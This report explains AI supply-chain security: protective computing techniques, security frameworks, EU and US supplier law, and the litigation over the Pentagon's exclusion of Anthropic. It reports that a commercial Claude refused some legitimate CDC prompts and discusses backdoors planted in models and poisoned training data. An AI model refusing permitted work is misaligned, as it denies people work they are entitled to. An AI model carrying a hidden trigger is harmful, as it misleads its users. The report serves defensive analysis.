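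Nobody can carry out the attack today because it needs a large quantum computer, and breaking the smallest versions of NIST's standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organisations that use those standards to change nothing for now. But the attack's advantage grows with n, and homomorphic encryption often uses values of 32,768 or more, while the standards use values between 256 and 1,024. Neither assessment covers homomorphic encryption, so its users have reason to ask for one that does, especially if they encrypt medical records that must stay secret for decades.

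### Protection by technique

None of the four techniques keeps a service running, and each adds ways for it to stop. A routine update can change a machine's measurement, causing customers' programs to reject the machine even though nobody has tampered with it. In the three-server example, the hospital gets no answer if any one server fails.

These techniques also do not check whether the model itself contains a backdoor. If the loan company in the 2022 backdoor paper ran its altered model on protected hardware, the attestation and a zero-knowledge proof for each decision would both be correct, but an applicant with the secret key would still get the loan.

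| Technique | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Backdoor already in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Protects prompts and weights from remote intruders and administrators, less well from anyone with physical access | Shows which code ran, and which weights if the code checks them | Not protected | Still works |
| Homomorphic encryption | Hides prompts and answers from the provider | Not protected | Not protected | Still works |
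| Multiparty computation | Hides prompts, and weights if the owner splits them, unless too many servers collude | Protected only in versions that detect false results | Not protected, and often worse because several servers must work at once | Still works |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hides weights from the customer, but not prompts from the provider | Proves that the committed weights produced the answer | Not protected | Still works |

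## What do security frameworks ask of buyers and suppliers?

A buyer can examine a supplier's practices as well as its product. Security frameworks are published sets of practices that an organisation can adopt, require of its suppliers or pay an auditor to check. Most were not written for AI. In an appendix to its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST wrote that existing frameworks could not "comprehensively address" evasion (inputs crafted to make a model err), model extraction, membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data), attacks on availability or other machine-learning attacks. Nor could they deal with the risks of third-party AI and of transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model trained for one purpose to another.

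This gap affects the hospital's letter-writing assistant because other companies trained and adapted its model and now run it. A framework that closed the gap would include guidance for the hospital on handling a backdoor that tests miss, a cloud host it has no contract with, a model that changes without notice, and a service that stops.

### NIST's clauses on suppliers

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) covers suppliers in a few short clauses. GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies on the risks that third parties bring, including infringement of intellectual property. GOVERN 6.2 calls for a contingency process for failures in third-party data or AI systems that the organisation considers high-risk. Under MAP 4.1 and 4.2, the organisation identifies the technical and legal risks of each component and documents its controls. MANAGE 3.2 covers the monitoring of pre-trained models.

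The hospital could satisfy these clauses with a list of components, a control for each and a plan for what to do if it loses its provider. The clauses describe outcomes and leave the method open, so even a thin plan might qualify. For backdoors, the most relevant clause is MEASURE 1.1, under which organisations should document the risks they cannot measure. Whoever approves the system can then at least see the risk, but documenting it does not make the model safer. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it.

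NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) applies to all kinds of computing. Its supply-chain category, GV.SC, has ten outcomes, six of which cover a supplier relationship from beginning to end. The buyer ranks suppliers by how critical they are (GV.SC-04), investigates them before signing (GV.SC-06) and puts security requirements in the contract (GV.SC-05). It monitors them throughout the relationship (GV.SC-07), includes them in its incident plans (GV.SC-08) and prepares for the end of the agreement (GV.SC-10). The other four outcomes concern the buyer's programme as a whole, including who is responsible for what.

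All of this suits the inference provider, but less so the free gateway library, because the hospital has no contract with the maintainers that could set requirements. The hospital can still rank the gateway as critical and monitor its releases.

### The draft profile and the control overlays

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (preliminary draft, December 2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It rates each of the framework's 106 outcomes from 1 (high priority) to 3 (foundational) for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Where NIST found nothing specific to AI, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

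For securing AI systems, NIST gives a rating of 1 to understanding which services the organisation depends on, and its accompanying advice includes backup plans. It gives legal and contractual requirements a 3, but describes the ratings as subjective and says that a 3 does not mean low priority.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), commenters found its references to the AI supply chain too generic and said that organisations should track training data as rigorously as code. NIST would prefer to address this in a separate section on the supply chain. Some commenters wanted AI bills of materials for audits, while others thought them too immature to include.

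NIST favours including them, with a proposed minimum list of fields that includes the sources of training data, the system prompts, any outside services, and evidence such as a hash of the weights that lets auditors confirm which model is running. The hash could reveal an undisclosed change of model, but without protected hardware the customer would have to trust the provider to report it accurately. NIST also asked participants how to spread accountability across the supply chain, which suggests that it had not settled the question.

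The control overlays are meant to be more concrete. US federal agencies choose their security measures from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of those controls to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlays are intended to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability.

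NIST planned to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, the project page had only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline covers predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, so it is of limited use for a system that writes letters. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) schedules an overview and four volumes of controls, one on generative AI, for 2026 to early 2027. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the finished suggestions as they like.

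### Why NIST now writes "SI"

"Super Intelligence" in the overlays' title means artificial intelligence. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, of 29 September 2026, directs US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed the overlays on 20 October, and its page for the draft profile is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. The page lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

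The draft keeps its old title because the order leaves earlier documents unchanged. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that SI includes everything federal law already defines as AI, so the order doesn't change which systems the law covers. Wiley also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and companies' compliance programmes. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. A buyer looking for federal guidance should search for both terms.

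In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) listed the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes of a discussion of the draft profile. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its next taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which introduces new vocabulary and concentrates on agents. Comments are open until 18 December.

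### What the joint guidance recommends for each component

The agencies' joint guidance is further along than NIST's drafts. Australia published it in October 2025, and its partners joined in releasing it in March 2026. For each risk, New Zealand's NCSC and its partners suggest a question to ask the vendor, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?", and describe measures that would make a good answer.

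The agencies advise buyers to get training data from reputable sources and to keep outside data on isolated machines until automated tests have scanned it. They also recommend checking hashes or signatures, but warn that these do not reveal changes made before publication. An organisation can limit the damage from a leak by removing identifying details or replacing sensitive records with synthetic ones.

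For models, the agencies recommend using file formats that hold only weights, keeping a register of approved versions, and testing each new version before use and periodically afterwards. They also suggest monitoring inputs and outputs. These measures work well against malicious files and gradual decline, but much less well against backdoors. The agencies also propose pruning (removing parts of the network) or fine-tuning to disrupt malicious changes, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments the backdoors survived three stages of clean training.

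The agencies also suggest training several models on different data and comparing their answers. If only one model were poisoned, its answer to a triggering input would stand out. They accept that the extra cost may be too high for lower-risk uses.

For software, they recommend conventional measures such as verifying signatures, scanning for malware, keeping a software bill of materials, installing security patches and giving each program only the permissions it needs. For infrastructure and hardware, they recommend signed drivers and firmware, verified boot (which lets a machine start only approved software), logs and a separate network for administrators.

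For third-party services, security frameworks recommend that buyers review a vendor's security practices and record before signing. The contract could limit the use of the customer's data for training, specify where the data is stored, grant audit rights, set continuity requirements and divide responsibilities. Buyers should also make sure that their direct suppliers, and the companies that supply them, report incidents when they discover them. If the companies involved in the October breaches had followed such a requirement, Fireworks's customers might have learned of their losses sooner.

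The agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures to apply, so a vendor that says it follows the guidance tells the hospital very little unless it also says which measures it chose.

### Records from inside the training process

The joint guidance mostly concerns components as they reach the buyer. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes what developers should record while making them. It recommends a manifest that gives the version, origin, hash and contents of every data source, along with any processing. It recommends the same records for fine-tuning and validation data.

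The coalition also wants developers to protect their training settings. A developer might take 80% of its training text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An insider who changed those proportions could bias the model without altering any document, so checking the files alone would not reveal the change.

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, throughout training. The coalition recommends signing each one and verifying it before training resumes. This would detect changes an intruder made to the weights in storage. Signing does not detect poisoned documents, but a manifest would help investigators trace them once someone noticed a problem.

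Another proposal is to record which system functions a model's software normally uses, then raise an alarm if the software does something unusual, such as opening a network connection. The coalition also counts retrieval tools, which find documents for a model to read, as part of the supply chain. It warns that so many parties contribute to an AI system that it may be hard to tell who was responsible for a failure.

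### The international and European standards

Auditors can check an organisation against ISO/IEC 27001 (2022), the main international standard for information security. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation chooses its security measures and maintains them. An annex lists 93 controls, five of which deal directly with suppliers:

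- 5.19 covers the risks of using a supplier's products and services.
- 5.20 covers security requirements in supplier agreements.
- 5.21 covers risks further up the technology supply chain.
- 5.22 covers monitoring suppliers and managing changes to their services.
- 5.23 covers choosing, using and leaving cloud services.

The hospital could treat a new version of a model as a change that needs review under control 5.22, but only if it knows about the new version. Control 5.30 covers keeping technology ready for disruption, which would include testing a fallback.

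ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) uses the same structure for managing AI. Its 38 controls include recording the provenance of data, documenting the tools and computing resources a system uses, and dividing responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. An organisation must also have a process to ensure that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI. The standard covers much more than security, including effects on individuals and society, and it has no test for a backdoor or a substituted model.

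ETSI EN 304 223 (2025), a European standard for the security of AI, is more specific. It is based on a British code of practice, and its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. It sets separate duties for developers, who create or adapt models, and system operators, who put them into use. The hospital is a system operator, and its contractor is a developer.

Under the standard, an operator that chooses a poorly documented model must record why, assess the risk and add compensating controls. Operators and developers must rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so the hospital could not simply accept the test scores on a model's page. Developers must publish hashes of the components they release. Operators must tell end users before updating a model, and their recovery plans must account for attacks on AI. The standard also recommends that developers offer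 previews of new versions and let customers choose a version. Of the finished documents, it comes closest to filling the gap that NIST described in 2023.

### What a certificate or a SOC 2 report attests

ISO writes its standards but does not certify anyone. An outside certification body audits the organisation and certifies that its management system met the standard within a stated scope. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The hospital should check that the scope includes the service it is buying, because a certificate for a company's head office may not cover its model servers. It should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, in which the company lists the controls it uses and explains why it leaves others out.

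A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a supplier's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security. The supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy, so a clean report may not cover outages. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, and a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

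Auditors usually test a sample of cases, so they can miss failures. Suppose a provider is required to close the accounts of departing staff within a day but fails to do so in 5% of cases. An auditor who checks 25 departures has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of finding no failures. A clean result is reasonable evidence that a control usually works, but an intruder may need only one account that was left open.

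The report may also exclude the provider's own suppliers. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor names a cloud host but does not test its controls, and the hospital has to ask for the host's report separately. Most reports also list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing their old keys. A customer that skips this list may wrongly assume that the provider operates these controls.

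Neither document is a test of a model. An auditor can confirm that a provider requires approval before anyone replaces a weights file, but this does not show whether the approved file contains a backdoor.

| Framework | What it demands of the buyer | What it demands of the supplier | Evidence | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Policies, component risks and contingency plans for third-party AI | The same, if the supplier adopts it | The organisation's own documents | No |
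| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, GV.SC | Rank, investigate, monitor and plan to leave suppliers | Whatever the buyer puts in the contract | The buyer's records and the supplier's answers | Voluntary for companies |
| Draft Cyber AI Profile | AI priorities for the same outcomes | The same, with roles still under discussion | No fixed form yet | No, still a draft |
| SP 800-53 overlays | Selected controls for each use of AI | Planned controls for developers | Assessment with NIST's existing methods | Optional, though the underlying catalogue binds US federal agencies |
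| Joint guidance | Question vendors, test components and write contract terms | Secure practices and prompt incident reports | Hashes, test results and bills of materials | No |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Secure the data, model and software it combines | Data manifests and signed checkpoints | Signed records | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Five supplier controls, if it adopts the standard | Its own security management system | Certificate and Statement of Applicability | Only through a contract or a law |
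| ISO/IEC 42001 | Divide responsibilities and check purchases against its AI policy | Its own AI management system | Certificate and Statement of Applicability | Only through a contract or a law |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Justify weak components, rerun evaluations and announce updates | Test models, publish hashes and supply security updates | Documentation and test results | Only through a contract or a law |
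| SOC 2 | Read the exclusions and operate the customer's controls | Describe its controls and let an accountant test them | Accountant's report | Only through a contract |

### How much of the gap remains

Hidden behaviour is still the hardest problem for frameworks to address. The newer documents name backdoors and poisoning, which is progress since 2023, but they cannot require a reliable test for them because none exists. Rerunning evaluations, as the ETSI standard requires, would detect poor performance but probably not a backdoor. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, supporting continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Monitoring may catch harmful behaviour when it occurs, but a doctor may already have seen a letter with the wrong dose.

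Suppliers' suppliers get more attention, mostly through instructions to identify them. The hospital can ask its provider for a list of subcontractors and require the provider to pass security terms on to them. It has no contract that lets it inspect the cloud host, and the provider may not know who supplies the host. The standards leave the buyer to compare the lists and check whether supposedly independent providers rent from the same data centre.

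Change management and signatures may both miss a silent change to a hosted model. Change management depends on the supplier announcing the change, and signatures help only if the customer holds the model file. The ETSI standard's rule on announcing updates helps when providers are honest, but it would not have revealed the faults that Anthropic itself took weeks to find in 2025. NIST's proposed field for evidence of the running model would come closer to revealing silent changes, if the final profile keeps the field and providers can supply the evidence.

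Availability remains the area that the frameworks cover least well, although NIST named it in the 2023 list. The joint guidance discusses poisoning that degrades a model, but mentions continuity only briefly, as a possible contract term. The general standards cover recovery more fully, including backups and rehearsals, but they assume that a restored service will do the same job as before, and a replacement model may not. They also don't explain how the hospital can cap the cost of a single request or prepare for a government order that removes a model overnight.

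### The case for ordinary controls

Some security specialists doubt that AI needs much of its own guidance. According to NIST's slides on the overlays, the necessary controls "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". SP 800-53 already has a family of supply-chain controls, including provenance records, supplier assessments, agreements to notify customers of a compromise, and checks that components are authentic. SAFE-AI, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, also builds on NIST's existing standards, adding threats from a catalogue of known attacks on AI.

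The incidents of 2026 largely support this view. Old rules about revoking keys, limiting permissions and watching for unusual access would have prevented or reduced the losses from LiteLLM's October release and the losses at Cursor and Uber. No investigator has publicly confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model. New frameworks also take up staff time. A small hospital may spend a month matching one list of controls to another and still leave an old key active.

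The argument is weaker where a supplier can do harm without breaking any ordinary control. The resellers that delivered a different model from the one they advertised did so without stealing a password or altering a signed file, and a customer with perfect access rules would have received the same false answers. A hospital with little to spend should still revoke its old keys and isolate its gateway before it buys a backdoor scanner, but it should also compare the provider's drafts with those from its own copy of the model. This check is inexpensive and isn't part of the ordinary controls.

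## What does the law require, and who answers when a supplier fails?

Security frameworks are mostly optional, but a hospital in the European Union has legal duties regarding its suppliers as soon as it sends them patients' notes. The hospital still has to answer to regulators and patients when a supplier's work goes wrong. Some EU laws also place duties directly on suppliers, and a few exempt people who give their software away.

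### The main EU duties

| Rule | Who holds the duty | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | A written agreement on information and technical access | The same dates |
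| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test the model, report serious incidents, secure the model and its infrastructure | 2 August 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 28 | Whoever decides how personal data is used, and the companies that process it | Careful choice of processors and a contract with set terms | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Both | Security suited to the risk | 25 May 2018 |
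| GDPR, Article 33 | Both | Prompt notice of breaches | 25 May 2018 |
| DORA, Articles 28 to 30 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A register of suppliers, checks on concentration, set contract terms and exit plans | 17 January 2025 |
| DORA, Article 31 | EU financial supervisors | Designation of critical technology suppliers for direct oversight | 17 January 2025 |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Larger organisations in listed sectors, including health | Risk management that covers suppliers and continuity | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
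| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected products | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to the dates in the table.

Article 15 is the closest EU law comes to regulating the attacks on models described earlier. It names data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The provider of a high-risk system must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. The Act sets no test for showing that a model is free of backdoors.

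The term "provider" here covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that commissions an assistant can therefore be its provider as well as its deployer. This matters little while the assistant only drafts letters, which is probably not a high-risk use. If the hospital began using it to rank emergency patients by urgency, that use would be high-risk, and Article 25 would make the hospital the provider even if another company had supplied the system.

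Article 25 requires a written agreement between a provider in that position and the companies whose parts it uses, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model.

Article 55 places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whoever uses them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Publishing the weights does not remove the duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Fine-tuning would not normally make the hospital's contractor such a developer, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines require the modification to use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

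### Personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is the controller of its patients' data, because it decides why and how the data is used. The contractor and the inference provider are processors, which act on the hospital's instructions. Article 28 allows the hospital to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The contract must cover confidentiality, security, audits, and the return or deletion of data when the service ends. A processor that used the notes for its own purpose, such as training a model to sell, would become a controller for that use and take on a controller's duties.

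The same article also covers companies that have no contract with the hospital. The inference provider needs the hospital's written authorisation before it uses another processor, such as a cloud host. The provider must impose the same data-protection duties on that processor, and remains fully liable to the hospital if the processor fails to meet them.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to protect the confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of their systems, and to be able to restore access after an incident. The GDPR's definition of a breach covers the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data as well as its disclosure, so a fault that wiped or corrupted patients' records could be a reportable breach even if no outsider saw them.

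When a processor discovers a breach, Article 33 requires it to tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from becoming aware to tell the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, a controller normally becomes aware when its processor informs it. If the provider discovers a theft on Monday morning and tells the hospital on Thursday morning, the hospital has until Sunday morning. It may send the details in stages, which helps when a supplier's first account is incomplete, as it was at Fireworks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

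A patient who suffers damage can claim full compensation from any controller or processor that was responsible for part of it. Whoever pays can then recover a share from the others. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the controller's instructions. The hospital can avoid liability by proving that it was not responsible in any way. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that it was inadequate. The hospital therefore needs records of how it chose and supervised its provider.

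NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, applies to most sizeable hospitals through national laws. Article 21 requires them to manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers, and to consider each supplier's weaknesses and development practices. It also requires backups and continuity plans. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be held liable for failures.

### Banks and their critical suppliers

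The rules are stricter in finance. Under Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank that buys technology services must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for its own compliance. It must also keep a register of its technology contracts and have a tested exit plan for services that support critical or important functions.

Article 29 deals with backups that share a weakness. Before signing a contract for such a service, the bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, whether the bank already depends on that supplier or closely connected ones, and how long the chain of subcontractors is. These checks would not reveal every shared cloud host.

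Article 30 requires every technology contract a bank signs to state where the supplier will process data, how the bank will get its data back if the supplier becomes insolvent, and what help the bank will receive after an incident. A contract for critical or important functions must also give the bank and its regulators unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and provide for a transition period in which the service continues while the bank moves elsewhere. A supplier might refuse these terms to an ordinary customer, but a bank that accepts such a refusal breaks the law.

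Under Article 31, EU supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system. They consider how much damage its failure would do, how many important institutions rely on it, and how easily those institutions could replace it. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of AI models, although several of the cloud companies host or sell them. Supervisors can inspect designated suppliers directly and fine those that refuse to cooperate, but the banks keep all of their own duties.

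### Software makers and the open-source exceptions

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product, or a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must also tell affected users. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

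The Act does not cover software that people develop and share without any commercial activity. Foundations and companies that provide lasting support to open-source projects, but do not sell them, have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that offers a free version and makes money from the same product can still count as a manufacturer. LiteLLM's malicious release of 21 October came after the reporting duty began, but the duty applied only if the company supplies its gateway commercially in the EU.

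Volunteers are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds a free library into its product must check that the library does not weaken the product's security, and must tell the library's maintainers about any flaw it finds. If the hospital installs a volunteer's library itself, no manufacturer is responsible for checking it, so the hospital must do so under the GDPR and NIS2.

A revised product liability directive, which follows the same approach, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Free software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for defects the software causes. A patient harmed by a wrong dose might be able to claim under the directive,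 but a hospital could not use it to recover its own business losses.

### What OpenAI's statement about TanStack proves

Several of these duties depend on what a supplier discloses after an attack. In May 2026 an attacker used the release pipeline of TanStack, an open-source software library, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attacker took limited credential material from some of the company's internal code repositories (Sharma, *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*). OpenAI said it found no evidence that customer data, its intellectual property or its published software had been compromised.

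OpenAI hired outside investigators, revoked credentials and sessions, and temporarily restricted how its staff could release code. It also replaced the certificates that identify its software and gave users until 26 June to update certain Mac apps.

A customer can use the statement to show what OpenAI knew and did, and when the customer received the information. The statement can also justify not notifying a regulator, if the customer has found nothing wrong in its own systems. But Sharma argues that it should be only the start of the customer's file. The AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system "under its authority", and a supplier cannot document what happened on the deployer's own machines.

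A hospital that used OpenAI's services could not tell from the statement whether any of its own programs had installed one of the 42 packages, whether staff had updated their Mac apps by the deadline, or whether a contractor had also been affected. It would have to check its software records, its computers and its other suppliers, and record the result and date of each check. "No evidence" of a loss is also weaker than evidence that no loss occurred. How much weaker depends on how complete the supplier's logs were, and public statements rarely include that information.

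Sharma does not claim that every attack on a supplier is a serious incident under the AI Act. A hospital that examined its systems and found no connection to the attack would normally have nothing to report under the Act, but it could explain why.

### Breach notices in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but all 50 states have breach-notice laws. These laws typically require a company that holds personal information for someone else to tell the owner of the information about a breach, and the owner to tell the people affected. This is why Uber, not Fireworks, notified the drivers whose licences were stolen.

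The deadlines and definitions differ between states. Since January 2026, businesses in California have generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify residents. Other states allow 45 or 60 days, or require notice only "without unreasonable delay". A company with customers across the country usually has to work out where each person lives to know which rules apply. Hospitals must also follow federal health-privacy rules, which give them at most 60 days to tell patients.

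Most state laws require notice only when a breach exposes a name combined with a sensitive detail, such as a driving licence or bank account number, and they usually exempt encrypted data if the key is safe. California and some other states include medical information. The theft of model weights would not normally require notice, and neither would the theft of a key that opened no personal records. The laws also do not cover outages or a provider that secretly swaps models. A customer that wants to be told about such events needs a notice clause in its contract.

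### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

US agencies can also exclude a supplier from their contracts if they consider it a security risk. In March 2026 the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, did this to Anthropic under two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results. The dispute was over whether a supplier is a security risk because it limits how customers may use its model and can change the model's behaviour in later versions.

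The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Department had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones and permitted offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During this period the Department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

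In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred.

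The Department held that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

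The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited the company's refusal of the new term and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also said that doubts about whether the software might stop working arose when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

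The Department acted under both of these laws:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" it |
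| Result in court | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the agency to decide in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately because challenges under the second law must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

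### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on particular contract terms. In her view, the Department had no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

Much of her ruling concerns what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that a deployed copy of Claude does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. It also cannot see the Department's prompts. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Department and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to use it. The ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

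The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates, and in later filings the government described the threat as a "poisoned" new version. Lin pointed out in the order that many suppliers of defence software could tamper with an update if they wanted to. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only officials' distrust of the company.

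Lin found that this distrust came largely from Anthropic's public criticism, so the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have made the same decision because Anthropic refused the contract term, even if the company had said nothing publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and no one had recorded a supply-chain concern. Michael had also written to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

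Lin also found that the Department had broken procedure by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, not explaining which milder measures it had considered, and taking its risk assessment from the wrong official. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, but it won on some points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's ruling left the Department free to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude.

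### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepts much of the same history but applies the broader statute. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for its view that Claude presented a risk covered by section 4713. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, in which a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

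According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can present a supply-chain risk. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why".

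Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's answer that the Department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The Department would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's further concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

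On less intrusive measures, the majority allowed Hegseth to make a clean break rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. It held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later received the evidence and replied, and its reply did not change the decision. It also rejected the First Amendment claim, concluding that the Department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulation of AI.

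Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. According to Bot Mutiny, she thought the law does not cover a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product, even if the government dislikes those limits. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

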